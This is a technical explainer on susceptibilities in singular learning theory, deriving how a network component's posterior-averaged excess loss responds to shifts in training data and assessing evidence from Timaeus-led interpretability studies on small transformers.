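# Susceptibilities: reading a neural network's structure from its response to changes in the data

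## Background: losses, posteriors and the levels at which a network can be described

A susceptibility measures how a property of a trained neural network would respond to a slight change in its training data. The term comes from physics, where the magnetic susceptibility of a material is the rate at which its magnetisation changes with an applied field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this version in *Structural Inference* to find internal structure in networks. They ask how strongly each part of a network would respond if the training data included slightly more computer code or legal text, for example, and then look for parts that respond alike. Much of the work comes from Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation founded in October 2023. The work rests on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings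 can fit the data equally well. It is not yet clear whether these responses give a usable description of a network that is more detailed than one overall number and less laborious to produce than a full account of its connections.

### Weights, loss and attention heads

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Write $w$ for the full list of them. A language model reads a context $x$, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability $p(y|x,w)$ for every token $y$ that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which for $n$ examples is

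$$L_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[-\log p(y_1|x_1,w) - \log p(y_2|x_2,w) - \cdots - \log p(y_n|x_n,w)\Big].$$

A probability of one half for the true next token contributes 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6. The population loss $L(w)$ is the same average taken over the whole distribution that the text comes from, rather than over a finite sample. Nobody can compute it exactly for real text, but the theory's definitions use it.

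Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer holds a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores the current position and those before it for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these proportions to mix information from those positions into the current one. A layer usually has several heads side by side, followed by a block (the MLP) that works on each position separately. Below, a component is any chosen subset of the weights, most often one attention head.

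Induction heads will come up repeatedly. In the context "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The usual mechanism takes two layers. In the first, a previous-token head marks each position with the identity of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as preceded by "cat". The induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that mark. Heads that work together in this way, with the connections between them, form a circuit.

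*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads matter not only for literal copying but also for large models' general ability to pick up patterns from their context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives direct evidence on a narrower task, predicting synthetic token sequences. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. The origin of induction heads is also fairly well understood, at least in small models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified two-layer transformer stays within a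 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's appearance. The induction circuit is therefore a natural thing to look for when testing a new method.

### The posterior, and its local version

Training ends at one weight setting, $w^*$. Many settings near it do almost as well, and the way the loss varies among them carries information about the network. To average over them one needs a probability distribution on weights. Singular learning theory uses the posterior

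$$p(w) \propto \exp\{-n\beta L(w)\}\,\varphi(w),$$

where the prior $\varphi$ is a starting distribution over weights and $n\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The larger $n\beta$ is, the more strongly the distribution excludes settings with high loss. At $n\beta = 30$, the value in Baker and colleagues' experiments, a setting whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about a twentieth of its density, if the prior treats the two alike. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the subject, call this the population posterior because it contains the population loss. Putting $L_n$ in place of $L$ gives the empirical posterior, which is the one that researchers can sample from. With $\beta = 1$ it is the ordinary posterior of Bayes' theorem.

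A posterior over all possible weights is the wrong object for studying one trained network. It spreads over solutions that have nothing to do with $w^*$, and sampling from it is infeasible at any realistic size. The remedy is to replace the prior with a Gaussian penalty on distance from $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right\}.$$

This is the local posterior. A larger $\gamma$ holds the samples closer to the trained weights. But someone has to choose $\gamma$, and any quantity computed from the samples may depend on the choice.

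### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

Different weight settings of a neural network often compute exactly the same function. Take a toy network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and suppose that the right answer is six times the input. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) are both perfect, and so is every other point on the curve $ab = 6$. Now let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(ab-6)^2$ and consider its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At (2, 3) it is

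$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $36 - 36 = 0$. The loss does not rise at all along the curve, and the matrix has no inverse.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitively the predictions depend on the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular, and neural networks are standard examples. The influence function, the classical formula for the effect of giving one training example more weight, multiplies by the inverse Hessian, which does not exist in a singular model. Averages and covariances over the posterior are still well defined there, which is Elliott and Murfet's main reason for building on them.

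The number of weights is also a poor measure of complexity for a singular model, since some combinations of weights do nothing. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a replacement, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Its estimator is $n\beta$ times the average excess loss,

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\langle L_n(w)\rangle - L_n(w^*)\big],$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the local posterior.

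The regular case shows why the factor $n\beta$ is needed. If the loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions, the posterior is approximately Gaussian at large $n\beta$. The loss rises faster in a steeper direction, but the weights vary less along it. These effects cancel, so every direction contributes the same amount, $\frac{1}{2n\beta}$, to the average excess loss. Summing over the $d$ directions and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $d/2$. The toy network has two weights, so its LLC would be 1 in the regular case, but it is ½ because only the direction across the curve contributes.

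The LLC also has a geometric interpretation, which Lau and colleagues use as its definition. In the simplest case, the volume of weight settings near $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. This makes $\lambda$ the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerated error halves. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the exponent is 1. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is much flatter around its minimum, it is ¼. A low LLC means the solution is simple, in the sense that the weights can be specified with little precision.

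Lau and colleagues' estimates of the local learning coefficient matched the true value in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where that value is known from theory. For transformers, there is usually no known value to compare with. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) express some confidence in the ordering of their estimates but do not vouch for the absolute values.

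One version of that paper's refined LLC lets only the weights of one component vary and holds the rest at their trained values. Another computes the loss on a different dataset, and the two can be combined. Wang and colleagues applied them to a two-layer attention-only transformer. Its two induction heads had nearly the same refined LLC on the full training data, but on computer code one had a clearly higher value than the other. This was consistent with a separate check, in which the passages where removing that head hurt performance most were richer in punctuation and special characters. A refined LLC is a single value for one component and one dataset, and a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that value changes as the data shift.

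### Three levels of description

The loss and the LLC each summarize the whole network in a single number, which can be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. The training loss reached zero in most runs and so did not distinguish them, but test accuracy differed, and the more accurate networks tended to have a lower LLC. Neither number, however, shows where in the network the difference lies.

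The opposite extreme is to trace single circuits by hand, as researchers did for induction heads. This yields an actual mechanism, but Barez and colleagues list three limitations. An explanation can capture one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most circuit-finding methods explain only how the model produces one specific token. The work also grows quickly with model size and the complexity of the behaviour.

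The level between these describes groups of components and the data patterns they serve, for instance "these five heads, and repeated sequences". Timaeus presents its tools as moving towards this level with increasing resolution, from the LLC to the refined LLC to susceptibilities. It calls this approach top-down, in contrast to the bottom-up tracing of mechanisms. A network might not have such a level, since its components could all respond to the data in much the same way, or each in its own way, and then there would be no groups to find.

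Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, have a practical reason to study a network's internal structure. Current methods shape behaviour largely through the choice of training data, without showing what the data build inside the network. Networks with equal training loss can generalise differently, as the ResNet18 runs did, and behavioural tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. The loss can even fall as a network becomes less general. Timaeus cites transformers that learned to solve regression problems given in their context. With an intermediate number of training tasks, they first learned a general method and later replaced it with one that memorised those tasks. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution, so the switch would look like progress to anyone tracking only the training loss.

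A lump of matter contains roughly $10^{23}$ particles, too many to track one by one, so physicists apply a field and measure how a bulk quantity responds. A paramagnet magnetises along an applied magnetic field and a diamagnet against it, so the sign of the response alone distinguishes two kinds of internal behaviour. The Ising model is a grid of up-or-down spins in which neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way. Its response to a magnetic field grows without limit near the critical temperature, where order sets in across the whole grid, so measuring the response can detect a collective change that is not visible in any single spin.

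Elliott and Murfet apply the scheme to neural networks by replacing the configuration of particles with the weights, the energy with the loss, and the field with a shift in the data distribution. Baker and colleagues also adopt a definition from condensed matter physics, in which internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses. This definition makes structure measurable, but it also makes structure easy to find, because any pattern in the responses counts as a sign of it. Whether that structure helps anyone understand or control a network is a separate empirical question.

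### What the evidence has to show

Four tests follow from this.

1. The responses must differ between components beyond one shared factor. If every head reacts to each kind of data in the same way, the measurements describe the data and not any division of labour in the network. This is a live worry: in Baker and colleagues' small transformer, one pattern common to all heads accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance in each layer, so any modules have to show up in the small remainder.

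2. The grouping must repeat across training runs and sampler settings. Baker and colleagues found the induction circuit in all four of the independently trained networks they examined. On the sampler the position is weaker. They used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which draws approximate posterior samples by taking noisy gradient steps, and they concede that the effect of its settings on the estimates "remains poorly understood".

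3. The grouping must agree with an independent method. Ablation, which means switching a head off and recording what happens to the loss, qualifies because it involves no posterior at all. Agreement with refined LLCs counts for less, since those estimates come from the same kind of sampling and could share its errors.

4. The responses must predict what an intervention does. If they describe how data shape structure, it should be possible to run the calculation backwards, as *Patterning* (2026) proposes: pick a structural change, compute the change in the training data that ought to produce it, retrain, and look. This is the hardest of the four to pass by accident. It also asks the most of the theory, which strictly covers only infinitesimal shifts in the data, whereas a retraining experiment has to make a finite one.

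## Theory: how a susceptibility is defined and why it equals a covariance

### Shifting the data

Let $q$ be the distribution of the training data and $q'$ the probe distribution, for instance computer code. For $h$ between 0 and 1, the mixture

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

describes a corpus in which a fraction $h$ of the examples come from the probe and the rest from the training distribution. With $h = 0.1$, one example in ten is extra code, on top of whatever code the training data already contained. The population loss is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions:

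$$L^h(w) = (1-h)\,L(w) + h\,L'(w) = L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w), \qquad \Delta L = L' - L,$$

where $L'$ is the population loss on the probe. $\Delta L(w)$ is therefore how much worse the weight setting $w$ does on the probe than on the training data.

Putting $L^h$ in place of $L$ in the population posterior gives one distribution over weights for each value of $h$. Now choose an observable $\phi(w)$ (not to be confused with the prior $\varphi$) and write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for its average under that distribution. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility of $\phi$ to the shift as

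$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

The division by $n\beta$ is a convention that cancels a factor which would otherwise appear in the result below.

Elliott and Murfet explain that the definition uses the population loss rather than the empirical one because a derivative needs something that varies smoothly. $L^h$ varies smoothly with $h$ by construction, but the loss on one fixed, finite sample does not belong to such a family. Baker and colleagues call the population posterior "annealed", while *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a follow-up on how susceptibilities develop during training, calls it "quenched".

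A mixture is only one way to change the data distribution. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to any parameter $h$ on which the data distribution depends smoothly. In one of its experiments, the data are square grids of occupied and empty sites in which an occupied path connects the bottom to the top, and $h$ controls how densely the sites are occupied.

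### From a derivative to a covariance

Write the average as a ratio of two integrals:

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{N(h)}{Z(h)}, \quad N(h) = \int \phi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw, \quad Z(h) = \int e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Only the exponential depends on $h$. Since $L^h = L + h\,\Delta L$, differentiating it brings down a factor $-n\beta\,\Delta L(w)$. At $h = 0$ this gives

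$$N'(0) = -n\beta\,Z(0)\,\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle, \qquad Z'(0) = -n\beta\,Z(0)\,\langle\Delta L\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets without a subscript are averages under the original, unshifted posterior. The quotient rule then yields

$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = \frac{N'(0)}{Z(0)} - \frac{N(0)}{Z(0)}\,\frac{Z'(0)}{Z(0)} = -n\beta\,\Big\langle \big(\phi - \langle\phi\rangle\big)\,\Delta L \Big\rangle.$$

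The right-hand side averages the product of $\Delta L$ and the deviation of $\phi$ from its mean, and this average is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$. Dividing by $n\beta$ leaves

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L].$$

The identity is exact for a fixed observable. It holds for any sample size and any shape of the loss, provided we can differentiate inside the integral.

The covariance formula is useful in practice because it requires only the posterior for the original data. Using the definition directly would mean also finding the posterior for slightly altered data, then comparing the averages under the two posteriors. To estimate the covariance, one samples weights near the trained network, records $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ for each sample, and checks whether they rise and fall together. For a new probe, one evaluates its loss at the weights already sampled, without retraining.

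*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains why a susceptibility equals a covariance by picturing the posterior as a cloud of sampled weight settings. Shifting the data by $h$ multiplies the importance of each sample by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$, so settings that do worse than average on the probe lose importance and those that do better gain it. With $n\beta = 30$ and $h = 0.01$, a sample whose $\Delta L$ is 1 higher than another's loses about a quarter of its importance relative to that other sample. The average of $\phi$ falls if the samples that lose importance tend to have high values of $\phi$, and it does not change, at least to first order, if $\phi$ is unrelated to $\Delta L$.

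In statistical physics this identity is the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which is much older than its use on neural networks. An external field of strength $h$ changes the energy of a configuration from $H$ to $H - hF$, and the response of an observable $\phi$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, F]$. (The sign is positive because the field lowers the energy where $F$ is large, whereas the data shift raises the loss where $\Delta L$ is large.) If both $\phi$ and $F$ are the magnetisation, the response is $\beta$ times the variance of the magnetisation. A magnet whose magnetisation fluctuates more with no field applied therefore responds more strongly to a field.

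Bayesian statisticians know the same relation from Gustafson's local case sensitivity, published in 1996. Each observation $i$ in a dataset gets a weight $\rho_i$, initially 1, that multiplies its loss in the posterior. The derivative of the posterior average of an observable $\phi$ with respect to $\rho_i$ is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \ell_i]$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that observation and the covariance is under the empirical posterior. The proof uses the same quotient rule. The quantity that researchers compute from a finite dataset therefore has a meaning of its own, whether or not it is a good estimate of the population version. When the observable is a neural network's loss on another example, this derivative is the Bayesian influence function. Baker and colleagues added an observable tied to one part of the network, and the idea of comparing many such responses.

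Wang, Donoway and Murfet note that "fluctuation–dissipation" is a loose name here and prefer "static fluctuation–response relation". The identity is static in that it compares averages under two settled distributions and does not describe the path that training takes between them. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts this with its own experiments, which perturb the optimiser and then continue training. A susceptibility can therefore be computed without retraining, but it does not follow that a retrained network would change by the predicted amount.

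The algebra holds for any distribution of the form above, so it does not guarantee that the posterior contains information about how the network is built. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), by Gordon, Baker and colleagues, states this missing premise as a hypothesis that the geometry of the loss encodes internal structure and that posterior averages give access to it. They tested part of this by replacing the loss-based posterior with a Gaussian that spreads equally in every direction. The responses of the 32 components then became extremely well correlated with one another, and a clustering of tokens in Pythia-14M, a small language model, found 288 groups instead of 510. More clusters are not better in themselves, but the reduced contrast between components suggests that part of the signal comes from the shape of the loss and not just from disturbing the weights at random.

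### One weight, worked through

In this example, the model has a single weight $w$ and loss $(z-w)^2/2$ on a data point $z$. The training data have mean 0 and the probe has mean 1. The prior is flat, the observable is $\phi = w$, and $n\beta = 30$.

Up to constants that do not depend on $w$, the training loss is $L(w) = w^2/2$ and the probe loss is $L'(w) = (w-1)^2/2$. Mixing them gives

$$L^h(w) = (1-h)\frac{w^2}{2} + h\,\frac{(w-1)^2}{2} = \frac{(w-h)^2}{2} + \text{constant}.$$

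The posterior is proportional to $e^{-30(w-h)^2/2}$, which is a Gaussian with mean $h$ and variance $1/30$. So $\langle w\rangle_h = h$, its derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, and $\chi = 1/30$.

For the covariance, only the original posterior is needed, with mean 0 and variance $1/30$. Here $\Delta L(w) = -w + \text{constant}$, and constants drop out of a covariance. Hence

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}[w, -w] = \mathrm{Var}(w) = \frac{1}{30}.$$

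At $h = 0.1$, the shift multiplies the importance of each sampled setting $w$ by a factor proportional to $e^{3w}$. The value of $e^{3w}$ is about 1.7 one standard deviation above the mean, at $w = 0.18$, and about 0.58 one standard deviation below it. This reweighting moves the mean from 0 to 0.1.

With the observable $w^2$ instead, the average under the shifted posterior is $h^2 + 1/30$. Its derivative at $h=0$ is zero, and so is the covariance of $w^2$ and $-w$. The data shift still moves the posterior, and at $h = 0.1$ the average of $w^2$ has risen from 0.033 to 0.043. A susceptibility of zero therefore means only that this observable has no first-order response, and the network may still respond to the change in the data.

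### One token at a time

A probe such as "computer code" contains many different patterns, and a single number for all of them says little about which ones matter. Baker and colleagues therefore also take the narrowest possible probe, which puts all its weight on one token $y$ in one context $x$. Its loss is $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y|x,w)$, and the covariance identity gives the per-token susceptibility

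$$\chi_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\ \ell_{xy} - L].$$

These values determine the susceptibility for every other probe. The probe loss is the average of $\ell_{xy}$ over the probe, so $\Delta L$ is the average of $\ell_{xy} - L$, and covariance is linear. Therefore

$$\chi = \sum_{x,y} q'(x,y)\,\chi_{xy}.$$

In the one-weight example, a data point $z$ replaces the token, and the same calculation gives $\chi_z = z/30$. Averaging $\chi_z$ over the probe, whose mean is 1, recovers $1/30$. Averaging it over the training data gives zero. This second average is zero in general, because shifting the training distribution towards itself changes nothing.

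The averaging formula is a theorem, but in practice its inputs are noisy estimates from separate sampling runs, so Baker and colleagues checked it. They had estimated the whole-probe susceptibilities using a 10 per cent mixture, so the averaged per-token values should be ten times as large. Across all heads and datasets, the best-fitting line had a slope of 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958.

Per-token susceptibilities are useful when positive and negative contributions cancel. For one head and a sample of general web text, the positive values added up to about 128,000 and the negative values to about −130,000, so the overall response was close to zero even though the head responded strongly to individual tokens. The values also depend on a token's context. The same head had positive values for "to" in ordinary sentences from scientific papers and negative values inside LaTeX commands.

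### The excess loss of one component

Nothing so far singles out a part of the network. For that, split the weights into $w = (u, v)$, where $v$ holds the weights of the component $C$ and $u$ holds all the others. Baker and colleagues use the observable

$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u - u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which the loss exceeds that of the trained network. The Dirac delta $\delta(u-u^*)$ restricts the average to settings in which every weight outside the component keeps its trained value. Because of the delta, $\phi_C$ has meaning only inside an integral, so it is not an ordinary function of the weights, as Elliott and Murfet remark. Samples in which all the weights have moved can't be used to estimate this average, so each component needs its own sampling run with the rest of the network frozen.

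The choice comes from the refined LLC. If $K = L - L(w^*)$ is the excess loss and $\langle\cdot\rangle_C$ is an average over the posterior in which only $v$ varies, then $n\beta\,\langle K\rangle_C$ is the component's refined LLC. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined LLC as the data shift.

"A kind of" is a necessary qualification. When the data shift, the posterior changes and so does the loss that enters the refined LLC, but the susceptibility keeps the original loss as its observable and tracks only the change in the posterior. Restricting everything to the component's own posterior, the full rate of change is

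$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dh} = (n\beta)^2\chi + n\beta\,\big\langle \Delta L(w) - \Delta L(w^*)\big\rangle_C.$$

The omitted term can be as large as the one that remains. Suppose a one-weight model has training loss $w^2/2$ and probe loss $w^2$. Its LLC is ½ for every mixture of the two, so the true rate of change is zero. The susceptibility is $-\mathrm{Cov}[w^2/2, w^2/2] = -1/(2(n\beta)^2)$, which on its own would give a rate of $-½$, but the omitted term contributes $+½$ and cancels it. Hitchcock and colleagues, who use the loss at $h$ as their observable in the grid experiment, do include a remainder of order $1/n$ in the covariance identity. That remainder is small in absolute terms, but as the example shows, the susceptibility may be just as small.

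The delta has a further effect, on the covariance itself. Differentiating the normalising constant $Z(h)$ brings in the posterior over all the weights, because the delta belongs to the observable and not to the distribution. Up to a positive factor that depends only on the component, Elliott and Murfet obtain

$$\chi_C = -\langle K\,\Delta L\rangle_C + \langle K\rangle_C\,\langle \Delta L\rangle,$$

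in which the last average runs over the full posterior. This would be an ordinary covariance if all three averages used the restricted one. Adding and subtracting a term separates the two parts:

$$\chi_C = -\mathrm{Cov}_C[K, \Delta L] + \langle K\rangle_C\,\big(\langle\Delta L\rangle - \langle\Delta L\rangle_C\big).$$

The covariance concerns variations of the component itself. The other term is a baseline containing $\langle\Delta L\rangle$, which is the same for every component. For a single token, the baseline is positive if disturbing the whole network raises the loss on that token, relative to the average token, more than disturbing the component alone does. Since $\langle K\rangle_C$ is normally positive, tokens whose relative loss rises especially sharply when the whole network is disturbed push all components towards positive values together. Some of the pattern that dominates every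 head in Baker and colleagues' small transformer could therefore come from the baseline, and only the rest from anything the heads have in common.

### The response matrix and its standardisation

The response matrix collects these susceptibilities. Each row corresponds to a probe or a token, and each column to a component. Each entry is the susceptibility of the column's observable to the row's data shift. Elliott and Murfet use the transpose. In Baker and colleagues' main analysis, the rows are 20,000 tokens from each of about a dozen subsets of the Pile, a large public text collection, and the columns are the eight attention heads of one layer.

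Apart from the factor $n\beta$, the matrix is a Jacobian, a table of first derivatives. It gives the change in every component's average excess loss for any small reweighting of the tokens. Tokens with proportional rows affect the components in the same pattern. If two columns are proportional, we cannot distinguish their components using the matrix alone. In structural inference, we look for such regularities, usually by first extracting the few patterns that account for most of the variation.

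The raw entries have arbitrary scales. Doubling a probe's distance from the training distribution in the same direction doubles its susceptibilities, so Baker and colleagues warn against comparing magnitudes between probes. The scales of the columns are also arbitrary, because the positive factor left out above differs between components and nobody estimates it.

Standardisation deals with the columns. For per-token susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues split the covariance into

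$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C, \ell_{xy}] + \mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C, L].$$

The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting the column's mean removes it. Dividing by the column's standard deviation then removes the unknown factor exactly, as Elliott and Murfet show. The result keeps the shape of a component's profile across tokens but not its overall strength.

Standardising also moves the zero point to the average of the tokens in the sample. With equal numbers of tokens from each subset, that average differs from the one over the training data, where code and web text are far more common than, for example, the Enron emails. *Towards Spectroscopy* then subtracts each token's mean across components, which removes most of the pattern that all components share. This also makes some components positive and others negative on nearly every token, so the sign then shows whether a component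 is above or below the token's mean.

### What the sign means

Baker and colleagues attach a mechanistic reading to the sign of the standardised value. Consider disturbing the weights of one head. If the disturbances that raise the loss overall also make the token $y$ less probable in its context, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility negative. They call this expression: the head appears to help predict $y$. If the disturbances that raise the overall loss make $y$ more probable, the susceptibility is positive, and they speak of suppression, because the trained head seems to hold that continuation back. *Embryology of a Language Model* adopts the same convention. (Readers who consult the original should note that the label for the standardised quantity there leaves out the minus sign of the formula above, while the accompanying table of signs needs it.)

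Read as a derivative, a negative per-token susceptibility means that giving the token more weight in the data would lower the component's average excess loss, and a positive one means that it would raise that loss. The terms "expression" and "suppression" involve more interpretation, because they turn a correlation under small random disturbances into a claim about what the head is for.

A component can have zero susceptibility for a token even when its weight directly affects the prediction, as an example with one weight $v$ shows. Let the training loss be $v^2/2$, with the trained weight at 0, and consider only the covariance term. A token with loss $v^2$ becomes less probable whichever way the weight moves, so its susceptibility is negative, which indicates expression. A token that becomes more probable whichever way the weight moves has a positive susceptibility, which indicates suppression.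 If a token's loss is $v$ plus a constant, moving the weight one way lowers the loss and moving it the other way raises it by the same amount. The covariance of $v^2/2$ and $v$ is zero, so the susceptibility for this token is zero.

Baker and colleagues tested this reading of the signs against an established notion of prediction and suppression that does not use a posterior. Each head computes a short list of numbers, called its neurons in this literature. The network's weight matrices determine how much each neuron adds directly to every token's logit, the score from which the model calculates that token's probability. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers them. If this reading is correct, heads with negative susceptibility for a token should on average raise its logit. For each head, they plotted a token's average susceptibility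 against the head's average direct effect on that token's logit. The fits explained almost none of the variation, and the slopes differed in sign between heads. Baker and colleagues therefore reject the proposed connection.

The test was coarse. Averaging over contexts removes differences like that between the two uses of "to", and averaging over a head's neurons can cancel promotion against suppression. First-layer heads may also act mostly through the second layer, which a direct effect on the logits does not capture. So the lack of agreement does not refute the reading, though agreement would have supported it.

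Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss after ablating a head, which means setting the head's output to zero. They did this for two heads, on code and on mathematics problems, and found a negligible correlation. They present this as a sign that susceptibilities are not redundant, which is fair. But if a negative susceptibility meant that the head helps to predict the token, removing the head should tend to increase that token's loss, and the correlation should be visible. Both measurements can be correct, because ablation is a large disturbance and the posterior covers small ones. In that case, "expression" describes how the head's weights and the token's loss vary together near the trained network, and it does not imply that the model would predict the token less well without the head.

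## Theory: what the response depends on in the loss landscape and in the data

The covariance behind a susceptibility depends on how the loss varies around the trained weights and on which patterns in the data the probe token follows. Elliott and Murfet work out the dependence on the loss landscape by expanding the covariance for large $n\beta$, and *Towards Spectroscopy* works out the dependence on the data. Some published conclusions go further than the formulas support.

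### Near an ordinary minimum

Write $t$ for $n\beta$, and suppose that $w^*$ is a minimum of the population loss with a positive definite Hessian $H$. Let $\Sigma = H^{-1}$. For large $t$ the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred on $w^*$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma/t$. Smooth observables are nearly linear over such a small region, so the covariance of two of them depends mainly on their gradients at $w^*$:

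$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\psi] = \frac{1}{t}\,\nabla\phi^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla\psi + O(t^{-2}).$$

Elliott and Murfet obtain this from the Laplace approximation, which expands an integral around the point where its integrand peaks. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of $H$, with $\lambda_i$ the curvature of the loss in direction $i$, the leading term is

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial w_i}.$$

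If the gradients are equal, a direction with curvature 0.1 contributes a hundred times as much as one with curvature 10, because the sampled weights vary more in directions where the loss rises slowly. A token can therefore have a large susceptibility if moving the weights in some direction changes both the network's prediction of that token and the observable, while raising the overall loss only slightly.

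The same expression appears in a much older calculation. Suppose we mix a fraction $h$ of probe data into the training data and retrain to the new minimum. To first order the minimum moves by $-h\,\Sigma\,\nabla\Delta L$, so the observable changes at the rate

$$\mathrm{IF} = -\nabla\phi^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla\Delta L.$$

This is the classical influence function. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews its derivation for a single training example. The derivation needs an invertible Hessian, which guarantees exactly one nearby minimum that moves smoothly as the example's weight changes. Comparing the two formulas gives $\chi = \mathrm{IF}/t + O(t^{-2})$. The factor $1/t$ comes only from dividing by $n\beta$ in the definition of $\chi$, so at large $t$ the posterior average and the retrained minimum respond at the same rate. In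 the earlier one-weight example, the influence function is 1 and the susceptibility is $1/30$.

People who compute influence functions for neural networks often add a constant $\gamma$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian to make it invertible. The Gaussian penalty in the local posterior has the same effect. Kreer and colleagues show that the local version of the covariance agrees, to leading order, with this damped influence function, and that the damping becomes negligible as the amount of data grows. With the population loss scaled as above, the penalty adds $\gamma/t$ to each curvature.

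### Excess loss responds at the next order

The observable in structural inference is the excess loss $K = L - L(w^*)$, restricted to one component of the network. The gradient of $K$ is zero at the minimum $w^*$, so the response has no $1/t$ term and begins at order $1/t^2$. The easiest case to start with is the whole network, with no restriction.

Raising $t$ slightly makes high-loss settings less important in the posterior. The quotient rule that produced the covariance identity then gives, for any fixed observable $\psi$,

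$$\mathrm{Cov}[K,\psi] = -\frac{d}{dt}\langle\psi\rangle.$$

So it is enough to know how posterior averages behave. For an observable that is zero at $w^*$, and a flat prior, Elliott and Murfet give

$$\langle\psi\rangle = \frac{1}{2t}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,\nabla^2\psi) - \nabla\psi^\top\Sigma\,\tau\Big] + O(t^{-2}), \qquad \tau_i = \sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}\Sigma_{jk},$$

where $\nabla^2\psi$ is the Hessian of $\psi$ and $T$ is the array of third derivatives of the loss, its cubic term. For a single token, take $\psi = \ell_{xy} - L$ and subtract its value at $w^*$, which does not affect the covariance. The gradient of $\psi$ is $\nabla\ell_{xy}$, since $\nabla L = 0$ at the minimum, and its Hessian is $\nabla^2\ell_{xy} - H$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

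$$\mathrm{Cov}[K,\ \ell_{xy}-L] = \frac{1}{2t^2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,\nabla^2\ell_{xy}) - d\Big] - \frac{1}{2t^2}\,\nabla\ell_{xy}^\top\,\Sigma\,\tau + O(t^{-3}),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. Elliott and Murfet reach the same formula by expanding the covariance directly. The susceptibility is minus this.

The trace term compares the token's own curvature with that of the average token. In eigenvector coordinates, it is the sum of $(\partial_i^2\ell_{xy}-\lambda_i)/\lambda_i$ over all directions. If a token's loss curves twice as sharply as average in one direction and matches the average in the rest, the sum is 1 and the term contributes $-1/(2t^2)$ to the susceptibility, which means the network expresses that token under the previous section's sign convention.

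The cubic term makes the loss rise faster on one side of the minimum than on the other. More samples fall on the gentler side, so the average weight is slightly off the minimum, by $-\Sigma\tau/(2t)$. For a loss close to $w^2/2 + w^3/10$ near zero, with $t=30$, the average weight is about $-0.01$. If a token's loss slopes in the direction of this displacement, the token becomes easier or harder to predict on average, and the last part of the formula accounts for this change.

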